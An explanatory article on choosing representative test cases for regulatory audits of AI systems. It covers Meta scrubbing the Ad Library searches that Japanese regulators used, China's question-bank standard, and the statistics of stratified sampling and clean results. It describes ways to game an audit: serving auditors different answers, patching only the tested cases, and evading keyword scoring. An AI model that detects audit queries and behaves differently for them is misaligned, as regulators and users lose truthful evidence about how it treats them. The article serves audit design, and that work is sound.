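# Choosing Test Cases for Regulatory Audits of AI Systems When Developers Learn What Is Tested

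## How regulators test AI systems, and what goes wrong when the cases are known

Regulators can find out how an AI system treats people by testing it. An auditor, meaning the regulator or a body that acts for it, tests the system on a limited number of cases and uses the results to draw a conclusion about the far larger number that the system handles in ordinary use. The developer (the company being audited, whether it built the system or only operates it) has a stake in the outcome, and if it learns which cases the auditor will use, it can make the system do well only on those. The results then provide very little evidence about how the system treats everyone else.

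### The Ad Library searches in Japan

In 2024 Japanese regulators faced a flood of scam ads on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, including fraudulent investment schemes and AI-made celebrity endorsements. They searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, to see how well the company was dealing with the problem. In December 2025 Reuters described Meta's response, based on internal company documents, in a report that the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management reprinted.

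Meta's staff noticed that regulators were using the company's ad library as a "simple test" of its work against scams. They worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched to find fraudulent ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent from the library and the platforms. In internal documents, they wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for officials, reporters and anyone else investigating the problem. A few months later, the staff were finding fewer than 100 fraudulent ads in a week, and in the last four days of the effort they found none. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan never imposed the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. It is unclear whether the clean search results influenced that decision, and the responsible ministry declined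 to comment.

Meta extended the method to other countries, with a keyword list for each "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the ad library so that Meta's enforcement systems would recheck every ad that a new search brought up.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that none of this was misleading. He said the deleted ads were removed from Meta's systems entirely, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. Each deletion did spare people a scam, but deletions can reduce what regulators find by far more than they reduce scam ads overall. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100,000 scam ads are running and regulators' searches turn up 1,000 of them. Deleting those 1,000 would remove everything the regulators found but only 1% of the scam ads. Stone also cited a 50% decline over the past year in users' reports of scams. That is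 better evidence, since users don't choose what to report based on regulators' search terms, though people who fail to recognise a scam won't report it.

The problem was larger than a few searches could show. Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. In Europe, where Meta also used the method, the European Commission said on 3 December 2026 that its investigators had found millions of deceptive ads with billions of views. That finding is preliminary, and Meta "firmly" rejects it, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). In a press release quoted in Smalley's *European Commission* (2026), Commission officials describe the risk as "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four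 annual risk assessments.

### The parts of an audit

Meta screens ads with AI. According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the screening systems block an ad only at 95% certainty of fraud. The Japanese regulators were therefore testing a deployed AI system and the staff who run it. Their searches had all the parts of a formal audit, in rough form.

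The *target population* is the set of cases about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion, in this example every ad that Meta showed in Japan over some period. The *audit set* is the cases the auditor examines, which in Japan were the ads that came up in the searches. The *measured quantity* was the number of scams among them. The *pass threshold* is the value at which the auditor is satisfied. In Japan it was informal. Meta expected that the government would make it verify its advertisers if scams stayed too visible. The *inference* is the step from the audit set to the target population, in this case from "few scams in our searches" to "few scams on the platforms".

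*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), a Chinese national standard for generative AI services in force since November 2025, requires the assessor to work from a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank covers 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. In two separate tests, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse and at most 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. Press accounts tend to confuse these tests and wrongly suggest that a chatbot must refuse 95% of the 2,000 questions. Because such questions are meant to provoke bad answers, the 90% score describes performance on the question bank and does not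 estimate how often an ordinary user gets a good answer.

Some audits have no threshold. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat as sources of voting advice. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, and in 56% of cases the chatbots recommended one of the same two parties (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Can you rely on AI chatbots for voting advice?*). For one chatbot the figure was above 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025, *AP warns*). Each party had the same number of profiles, so a chatbot that matched profiles to parties correctly would have recommended all the parties about equally often. The authority also compared the answers with those of two established voting-advice websites, and it warned voters against using chatbots to choose a party. It wanted to learn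 what advice real voters get, and tests with constructed profiles can show this only to the extent that the profiles resemble those voters.

### Access, and who does the testing

The Dutch authority and the Japanese regulators both had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to a system and read its outputs but could not see the model's weights or code. Anyone who uses a chatbot has the same access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should get at least this much, because an auditor can attribute an output to the system beyond dispute, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The same test also works on systems with different internals, and the developer keeps its trade secrets. Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot reveal some things, such as the developer's intentions and whether it followed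 good practice.

Another weakness of black-box testing, and a more important one here, is that the developer runs the system the auditor uses to submit tests. Meta operated the search tool that the Japanese regulators typed their keywords into, and a company that serves a model over the internet receives every test question on its own computers.

AI systems are tested by public authorities, independent auditors and the developers themselves. Public authorities sometimes test on their own initiative, as the Dutch one did. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has sent teams to companies' offices to put batches of questions to their models, but Chinese companies must also test their own models before launch. Independent auditors check large online platforms every year under the EU's Digital Services Act, and automated hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144, according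 to Cen and Alur's survey of audit laws. Under the EU's AI Act, either the provider or an outside "notified body" assesses high-risk systems. Developers know everything about the tests they run themselves, and least about those a regulator runs through an ordinary user account without telling anyone.

### When a sample supports a conclusion

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that the system complies with the law, and rejects it only if the sample would be too unlikely under that presumption. Random selection lets the auditor draw conclusions about the population from the sample, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows.

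That reasoning assumes that drawing a case doesn't change it, which is so obviously true in most sampling that people rarely state it. An inspector who opens 50 jars in a warehouse of 10,000 can generalise to the other 9,950 because the factory filled all of them before anyone knew which 50 the inspector would pick. But an AI system produces each answer when somebody asks for it, which may be after the developer has found out who is asking and what they are asking.

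In symbols, let $y_i(S)$ be the system's result on case $i$ when the auditor has drawn the audit set $S$. Random sampling supports an inference to the target population only if

$$y_i(S) = y_i \quad \text{for every case } i \text{ and every possible draw } S,$$

that is, only if the system's behaviour on each case does not depend on which cases the auditor drew. The auditor sees results for cases inside $S$, and users live with the results for cases outside it. When the two differ, the sample average is an accurate estimate of a service that only auditors receive. A bigger sample is no cure, because the margin of error then narrows around the wrong number.

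A developer who knows the test cases can sometimes pass an audit by changing very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), which cites the Ad Library case as an example of the danger, describes an auditor who compares how often a system gives a favourable decision to each of two groups. The auditor sends 200 queries from each group and fails the system if the gap between the two rates exceeds a set tolerance. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so a developer whose gap is one percentage point too wide can pass by changing two answers, without changing its deployed model. This works because the developer can see which queries belong to the audit. If it knows only that the auditor will draw at random from a much larger set, and cannot find out which cases were drawn, it has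 to bring its answers into line across the whole set to be confident of passing.

A developer can still improve its system under this condition. Taiwan, for example, required Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers and set a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. In Meta's tests, such verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Verification stops an unverified advertiser whether or not a regulator searches for the ad, so a random sample of Taiwanese ads afterwards would have reflected a real change. Meta's analysts also found that its systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which the sample would have missed because those countries lay outside any target population a Taiwanese auditor would choose. Meta put the cost of verification worldwide at roughly $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Cleaning up a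 list of known searches costs far less, which gives a developer a motive to fix the audit set without improving the population it is drawn from.

### What a developer may know

"Knowing the test" can mean at least five things, and they damage the auditor's inference at different points.

A developer may know *the exact cases*. Meta came close to this in Japan, where it reconstructed the likely searches from what users of the library typed. Such knowledge directly undermines the independence condition, because the developer can treat the drawn cases differently from all others.

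A developer may know *the candidate pool*, the larger collection from which the auditor draws the audit set, as a company does if it holds the Chinese question bank. At the minimum sizes, the auditor draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, so each question has an even chance of being drawn and it makes sense for the company to prepare for all of them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's suggested training measures include building a bank of risky test questions and using it to optimise the model. If a company does that with the assessment bank, its results on the 1,000 randomly drawn questions are still a fair guide to its results on the other 1,000, but not to how the model handles questions that users think up themselves. The duty to update the bank at least once a month reduces this problem only to the extent that the new questions differ from the old ones.

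A developer can know *the test distribution*, the rule by which someone produces or draws the cases, without seeing a single question. The published Chinese standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risk types and at least 20 for each of the other 14. That fixes the topics of 1,130 questions, more than half of a minimum-sized bank, and anyone can write practice questions to the same specification. An industry of specialised agencies already helps companies prepare for the test, much as tutors prepare pupils for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025). This may be the most benign of the five kinds of knowledge, because a model that does well on every question of a certain kind has learned something general. How much that helps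 users depends on whether their questions are of that kind.

Audit dates are often public by law. Under Local Law 144, an auditor examines a hiring tool before its first use and then annually. An employer that could predict the week of the audit could run a more careful version of the tool during that week. Even if the auditor's sample represented the week perfectly, it might not represent the rest of the year.

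Finally, a developer may know *the scoring rule*. Chinese assessors may score answers with keyword lists and automatic classifiers, so a developer that had the keywords could train its model to avoid the words and keep the content. The score would then no longer measure what the regulator cares about, even if the test questions were sampled faultlessly. The standard does rule out one trick of this kind. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on safety, but it would exceed the 5% limit on refusing ordinary questions.

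Developers can sometimes work out what regulators test without being told. In a 2024 *Financial Times* interview, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described an audit by the Cyberspace Administration. Officials sat in the company's conference room, and the model failed for a reason that "wasn't very clear". The company asked its peers, and after "a bit of guessing and adjusting" and some months of work, the model passed on the second attempt. This is one anonymous account, and it leaves open whether the adjustments changed how the model behaved for its users or only for the officials.

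## What makes a sample of test cases representative

A sample of test cases is representative if an auditor can use it to estimate a stated quantity in the target population with a known margin of error. This definition is more exact than the common idea of a miniature population with everything in the right proportions. The auditor has to name both the population and the quantity, because a sample that is good for estimating one quantity can be useless for estimating another.

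Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 of a chatbot's conversations at random and finds bad answers in 20 of them. The overall rate of bad answers is then about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. Suppose also that one conversation in 100,000 ends in disaster, say because the chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a medicine. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a day, about ten of them end in disaster. But the auditor's sample, though large enough to estimate the overall rate well, has only about a 1% chance of including even one such conversation.

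In the system card for its GPT-5.5 model (a document the developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), OpenAI distinguishes between test cases that represent hard cases and those that represent all traffic. One test set contains conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data". OpenAI built that set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For ordinary use, it ran a separate evaluation with prompts meant to represent how the public uses ChatGPT.

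### Choosing the population and its weights

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that teachers who plan lessons with an AI model use it very differently from programmers. Use also changes after launch, partly because people adapt to the system. "The users of this model" is therefore too vague to sample from, and an auditor has to specify which uses count, in which places and over what period, and whether to include people who misuse the system.

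The auditor must then decide how much each case counts. Take an invented assistant whose use is 95% routine, 4% financial and 1% medical, and which fails in 0.5% of routine cases, 2% of financial ones and 10% of medical ones. If every use counts equally, the overall failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.04 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 10\% = 0.655\%.$$

This is the right figure for someone who wants to know how often the assistant fails overall, but it is a poor measure of how often medical users encounter failures. If the medical failure rate doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.755%.

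An auditor can weight failures by how much harm they do. In 100,000 uses, the assistant fails 475 times on routine matters, 80 times on financial ones and 100 times on medical ones. If a financial failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, and a medical failure a hundred times as much, then medical cases account for 15% of the failures and 89% of the harm. These multipliers are invented, and in a real audit somebody would have to defend them, which is probably one reason auditors prefer to count failures.

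An auditor can also give each affected group the same weight, however much its members use the system. If the three kinds of use came from three separate groups of people, the average across groups would be 4.2%, and the rate for the worst-served group would be 10%. The Dutch data protection authority made a similar choice when it tested chatbots with the same number of voter profiles for every party, large or small. None of these weightings is correct in general, but a developer whose system fails a small group badly will look best under the first, so the auditor should choose before seeing any results.

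### Random, stratified and risk-based sampling

In simple random sampling, every case in the population has the same chance of selection. If an auditor examines 1,000 of the million cases a system has handled and finds seven failures, the results alone prove only that between 7 and 999,007 of the million cases failed, or between 0.0007% and 99.9%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI outputs by hand, distinguishes such limits from the margin of error that comes from random selection. If the 1,000 cases were chosen at random, the auditor can estimate the failure rate at 0.7%, give or take half a percentage point.

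That margin depends on the size of the sample and very little on the size of the population. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a hand check of 1,000 publications from a collection of 19,405. For a rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, its formula gives a 95% margin of 3.0 percentage points. If the collection had contained billions of publications, the margin would have been 3.1 points. A very large platform doesn't need a much larger sample than a medium-sized one, unless the auditor wants to know about small parts of it.

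Simple random sampling works badly for small parts of the population because it selects few cases from them. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which subject experts first name the characteristics that might affect the system's performance, such as transaction type or region. The tester then establishes each stratum's real share of use and draws cases at random within it. If the sample keeps to the real shares, however, a stratum with 1% of use still gets only about ten cases in 1,000. To learn more about that stratum, the tester has to oversample it and correct for this afterwards.

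Auditors can correct for unequal selection probabilities by weighting each case by the inverse of its probability. If an auditor draws 300 medical cases from 10,000, each had a 3% chance of selection and represents $1/0.03 \approx 33$ cases. In general, a case from stratum $h$ has weight $N_h/n_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of cases in the stratum and $n_h$ is the number the auditor drew from it.

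Poorly chosen strata make the estimate less precise, but it is still valid. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sorts a model's answers into strata by the model's self-reported confidence. Its estimate is valid even if that confidence is badly off, because it draws answers at random within each stratum and weights the results afterwards.

Risk-based sampling tests more heavily where failures are more likely or more serious. An auditor who samples this way can still calculate a margin of error if every case has a known chance of selection. One way is to make each case's chance proportional to some measure of its size. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) considers this option for audits of online platforms. If an auditor selects posts in proportion to their number of views, the unweighted share of illegal posts in the sample estimates the share of views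 that went to illegal posts. Estimating the share of posts that are illegal requires weighting the sample.

Other auditors select risky cases by judgement. TikTok, for example, checks for election misinformation by looking at top-rated videos and high-priority events. This may well be the best way to find problems, but auditors can't use the results to estimate how common misinformation is across the whole platform, because nobody knows each video's chance of selection.

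Finding failures and estimating how common they are can require different test cases. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify computer code. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good for finding failures early, but measures taken from its internal representation of the code were more dependable for estimating accuracy. Methods from the statistical sampling literature did not consistently sacrifice one aim for the other, and results varied a good deal between tasks. Auditors can also use earlier results to choose later cases, which complicates the weights further.

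### The three-group example worked through

Suppose the auditor of the invented assistant can afford 1,000 tests. A simple random sample will contain about 950 routine cases, 40 financial ones and 10 medical ones. For a failure rate $p$ and $n$ independent cases, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 0.26 percentage points for the overall rate of 0.655%. For the medical rate it is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/10}$, or 9.5 points, which is almost as large as the 10% rate itself. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing no medical failures.

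Now let the auditor draw 400 routine, 300 financial and 300 medical cases. On average 2, 6 and 30 of them fail. That makes 38 failures in 1,000, or 3.8%, nearly six times the true overall rate. Nothing has gone wrong with the tests. The sample is 30% medical while real use is 1% medical, and the auditor has to weight the three results by their shares of use:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h = 0.95 \times \frac{2}{400} + 0.04 \times \frac{6}{300} + 0.01 \times \frac{30}{300} = 0.655\%.$$

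Here $W_h$ is the share of stratum $h$ in real use and $\hat p_h$ its failure rate in the sample. The standard error of the weighted estimate is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}},$$

which comes to 0.34 percentage points.

| Quantity | True rate | Standard error, simple random sample | Standard error, 400/300/300 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine failures | 0.5% | 0.23 points | 0.35 points |
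| Financial failures | 2% | 2.2 points | 0.81 points |
| Medical failures | 10% | 9.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Overall failures | 0.655% | 0.26 points | 0.34 points |

The stratified sample measures the medical failure rate more than five times as precisely, but the overall failure rate somewhat less precisely. The overall rate depends mainly on routine cases, and the auditor now has only 400 of them. In a population of a million, each one represents 2,375 cases, so one additional routine failure raises the overall estimate by 0.24 percentage points.

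An auditor who wanted only the overall rate would do best with about 886 routine, 74 financial and 40 medical cases, which would give a standard error of 0.24 points. This split follows the rule of giving more cases to strata with larger weights and more variable results, which *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmark scores, also recommends. The auditor should set the numbers from a pilot, because adjusting them after seeing the final results can bias the estimate.

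With so few failures, the usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate is unreliable. For the 400/300/300 sample, it starts just below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate. An auditor should instead use an exact method for small counts here.

Errors in the weights also bias the estimate. If medical use is really 2% of the total, and routine use is correspondingly lower, the true overall rate is 0.75%, but an auditor who weights by the old shares will report 0.655% however many cases they test. The shares usually come from the developer's own records.

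### What a clean result shows

If no test case fails, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero, which would suggest complete certainty. Bootstrapping, which Albertini and colleagues recommend for margins of error, has the same problem. It draws new samples from the test results, and if those contain no failures, neither will the new samples.

A sensible upper bound comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very surprising. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent cases all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

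$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 corresponds to a 95% confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many documents match a description, uses a 90% level, so its number is 2.3.

Medical researchers have long known the rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and says it also works for subgroups,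 such as an age group.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates upper bounds on the failure rates of AI models that pass every prompt in a safety test. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such prompts is 0.57%, or one in 174. That result is useful if the concern is a failure rate of several percent, but it is weak evidence about rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance. Even with 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, a model that fails once in 10,000 would have a clean result 81% of the time.

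In the three-group example, ten medical cases without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only medical failure rates above 26% (calculated exactly, because the rule of three is too rough for such a small sample). With 300 such cases, the auditor could rule out rates above 1%. To show with the same confidence that a disaster happens in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, an auditor would need about 300,000 conversations without a disaster. Few regulators can pay for that, particularly if people have to judge the answers.

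The rule also assumes that the auditor would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before interpreting a count of zero. In an AI audit, if the person or program grading the answers catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

Independence is harder to secure. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will tend to handle the others well too. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

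$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 1,000 prompts are worth about 294 independent ones.

Auditors may also be unsure whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported in the Claude 2 model card that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of the prompts. As Kaur observes, readers can use the published numbers to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, roughly 0.3% to 3.1%, but not the share of responses that are harmful. For most purposes the share of harmful responses matters more, because responses are what users receive.

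Asking each question many times can reveal more about rare failures from a modest number of cases. A model may answer the same question safely 99 times and dangerously the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a dangerous answer to each question in a test set. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate to the worst question that a much larger number of users would ask. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the risk. The forecasts are sensitive to which questions happen to be in the test set. They also assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as real ones, so they solve the problem of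 scale but not of representativeness.

### Where the cases come from

Usage logs are the obvious source because they record what people did, but they omit people who gave up on the system, and their contents may change before an auditor sees them. On social media, a sample of uploads shows how much illegal material arrives, but measuring what users see requires a sample taken after moderation. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which the available data shrank by about 2% a month over the first 18 months, or more than a fifth in a year. The missing posts are unlikely to be typical, because platforms remove posts for breaking their rules. Logs also contain private information, and the developer holds them.

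Public datasets are cheap and let different auditors compare their results, but they may bear little resemblance to real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. An auditor can't use a clean result on such prompts to set an upper limit on failures in ordinary use without some reason to think that performance carries over. The datasets were designed to imitate attackers, so their difference from ordinary queries isn't a flaw. It is unknown whether they imitate attackers well, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

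Written scenarios, such as the voter profiles in the Dutch test, give the auditor the most control. An auditor can write 300 medical questions even if the logs contain only ten, and can change one detail at a time, such as the sex of a job applicant. But an invented question has no selection probability from which to calculate a weight. Auditors sometimes weight written cases by each category's share of use in the logs. This corrects the mix of routine, financial and medical questions, but it doesn't ensure that the invented medical questions resemble the ones patients ask.

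### Samples that the developer supplies

Developers sometimes provide the cases themselves, because the data are confidential or nobody else has them. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how well a supervisory authority could detect when such a sample was unrepresentative. In their set-up, the developer gives an auditor part of its dataset. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable decisions for the less favoured group divided by the rate for the more favoured one. A common legal standard requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The authority can obtain the full dataset and check whether the sample fairly reflects it.

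In most of the checks, the authority draws many random samples from the full dataset, each the same size as the developer's sample, and measures how much each one differs from the full dataset. This shows how much difference chance alone produces. The authority rejects the developer's sample if it is further from the full dataset than 95% of the random samples are.

There are several ways to measure how much a sample differs from the full data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how common each combination of characteristics is in the two sets. The Wasserstein distance is the least total change to individual records that would turn one set into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of a large family of functions of the data. Lafargue and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and has its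 own standard threshold. They applied some of the measures both to all the variables and to the decisions and group membership alone, which gave them seven tests in total.

They then built misleading samples from seven datasets whose true ratios were all below 0.8, and recorded the highest ratio that passed all seven tests.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, sample of 10% | Highest undetected, sample of 20% |
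|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Income (second dataset) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In four of the datasets, the tests caught every sample that came near the legal standard. In the other three, a system that failed on the full data could pass undetected even with a sample of 20% of the data. Two of these started with ratios fairly close to 0.8. The third, the bank fraud data, did not, but only about 1% of its outcomes were positive. Rare outcomes are hard for these tests, as they are for any sample, because a small change to the sample can move the ratio a long way.

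The figures are for a developer who knows which tests the authority will run, so they are close to a worst case. Running seven tests also creates a risk for honest developers. Each test wrongly rejects 5% of honest samples, so if the tests were independent, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. The true figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but an authority that treats any failure as proof of fraud will accuse some honest developers.

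Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the developer choose the sample freely, to keep the right to see the full data or ask for more, and to require large samples, which did most to limit manipulation in their experiments. The first recommendation seems the most important, because an authority that can obtain the full dataset can draw its own random sample instead of guessing whether someone else's was honest. Even then, it learns only whether the sample reflects the developer's dataset. If that dataset leaves out some of the people the system affects, a sample that reflects it will too.

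### EU rules on audit sampling

The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act. Under Article 12, auditors must choose the sample size and sampling method "without interference by the audited provider" and justify both in their report.

The sample must also be representative, and the regulation lists what auditors should consider, as appropriate. The sample should reflect the whole audited period, which begins where the previous audit's period ended, and account for changes to the service and its circumstances during that time. Auditors should also consider whether personalisation makes the system treat people differently, and whether the sample covers groups such as minors and minorities. An auditor who followed all this would have largely defined a target population and its strata.

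Article 12 of the regulation sets no minimum sample size, confidence level or margin of error. The regulation mentions a margin of error only in the explanatory text before the articles, which suggests that auditors might sample from the different groups that personalisation creates "or identify the margin of error" and explain why it is acceptable. An auditor who samples from every group still needs to know how uncertain each result is, so the two are not really alternatives.

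Sekwenz and colleagues examined 19 of the first reports under the Act and found that platforms and auditors handled sampling in widely different ways. Snapchat takes daily random samples to estimate how much of its content breaks the rules, with a stated margin of five percentage points. YouTube publishes a similar estimate without the sample size. Among the auditing firms, KPMG mostly sampled at random and took more cases where it saw more risk. Deloitte sometimes relied on its auditors' judgement instead of statistical sampling, without explaining in its reports when or why.

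EY gave the most detail. Its reports describe a sample of 25 items when there are more than 250, and at least 15 more if some of the 25 are faulty. By the exact version of the rule of three, if none of the 25 is faulty, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 11.3% of all items are. One fault in 40 gives the same bound, which may be why the larger sample has 40 items. Such samples make sense for checking whether a company follows a procedure, especially alongside other evidence. They would be far too small to estimate how often a recommendation algorithm shows children something harmful, where even a rate of 1% would be alarming.

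The ban on interference stops a platform from telling the auditor which records to pick, but the records still come from the platform, and a random sample from an incomplete list represents only the records on that list. The European Commission foresaw this problem. The regulation counts omissions in the data a company provides, and errors in the test environment it makes available, as "misstatements" that the auditor is supposed to detect. To detect them, an auditor needs a source of cases that the platform doesn't control, such as user complaints or accounts the auditor has set up.

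## How a system can be fitted to known cases

Developers who know which cases an auditor will use can respond in several ways. Some are dishonest and some are what a regulator would want, but all can produce the same audit result.

### Four responses to a known test

A hypothetical chatbot answers questions about medicines. In one of the auditor's known cases, a user asks how much of a painkiller to give a child who weighs 12 kilos, and the chatbot suggests too much.

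The developer may alter the answers it gives the auditor. The auditor then sees a safe dose, while a parent who asks the same question still gets the dangerous one. This works only if the developer can tell the auditor's questions from everyone else's.

The developer may *correct only the tested cases*, for instance by storing a safe answer to that exact question. The stored answer helps any parent who asks that question, but not one whose child weighs 14 kilos instead of the weight in the test.

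A developer may *train its chatbot on material like the test*, such as thousands of practice questions about doses, written in the auditor's style. The chatbot will probably do better on new questions in that style, including ones the auditor hasn't written yet, but it may or may not do better with a parent who misspells the drug and forgets to mention the child's weight.

Or it may *improve the system generally*. The chatbot could look up every dose in a reliable reference work and ask for the weight if it is missing, which would help nearly everyone who asks about doses.

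| Response | Tested question, asked by a user | New question of the same kind | Other real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the auditor's answers | No change | No change | No change |
| Correcting only the tested cases | Better | No change | No change |
| Training on material like the test | Better | Usually better | Uncertain |
| Improving the system generally | Better | Better | Better |

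The auditor's own results improve in every row, so they can't show which response the developer chose.

Meta corrected the tested cases in Japan if its spokesman is right that the deleted ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the Ad Library. Hiding the ads in the library while leaving them running on Facebook would have changed only what the auditor saw.

### Where the boundaries are hard to draw

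A developer who fixes every published failure may have fixed the underlying problem or only the published cases. In January 2026 the Guardian reported problems with Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that seriously ill people might wrongly conclude that they were well and skip follow-up appointments, according to The Independent. Google removed the summaries for the exact questions the Guardian had cited, and a spokesperson said that the company makes "broad improvements". But Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* noted that the reworded search "lft reference range" still produced a summary.

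Google seems at first to have corrected only the tested cases. But TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that the summaries for the reworded searches were also gone several hours after the Guardian published its story. Google may have made a wider change, or someone there may have read about the reworded searches in the story and removed those summaries too. A tester would need to try unpublished wordings to find out which.

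Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tried to fix the cause of a failure rather than individual cases. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo found a software problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. Yet in January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded its 24th violation by a Waymo car, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo replied that it had seen "material improvement" since the update (The Independent's *Waymo cars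 are still breaking the law in Austin*).

Both accounts could be true, because the district's total leaves out the buses the cars passed correctly, so we can't calculate a violation rate from it. Waymo seems to have made a real but only partly successful attempt at general improvement. People could find this out because the cars have new encounters with buses every school day, and Waymo can't prepare for each one individually.

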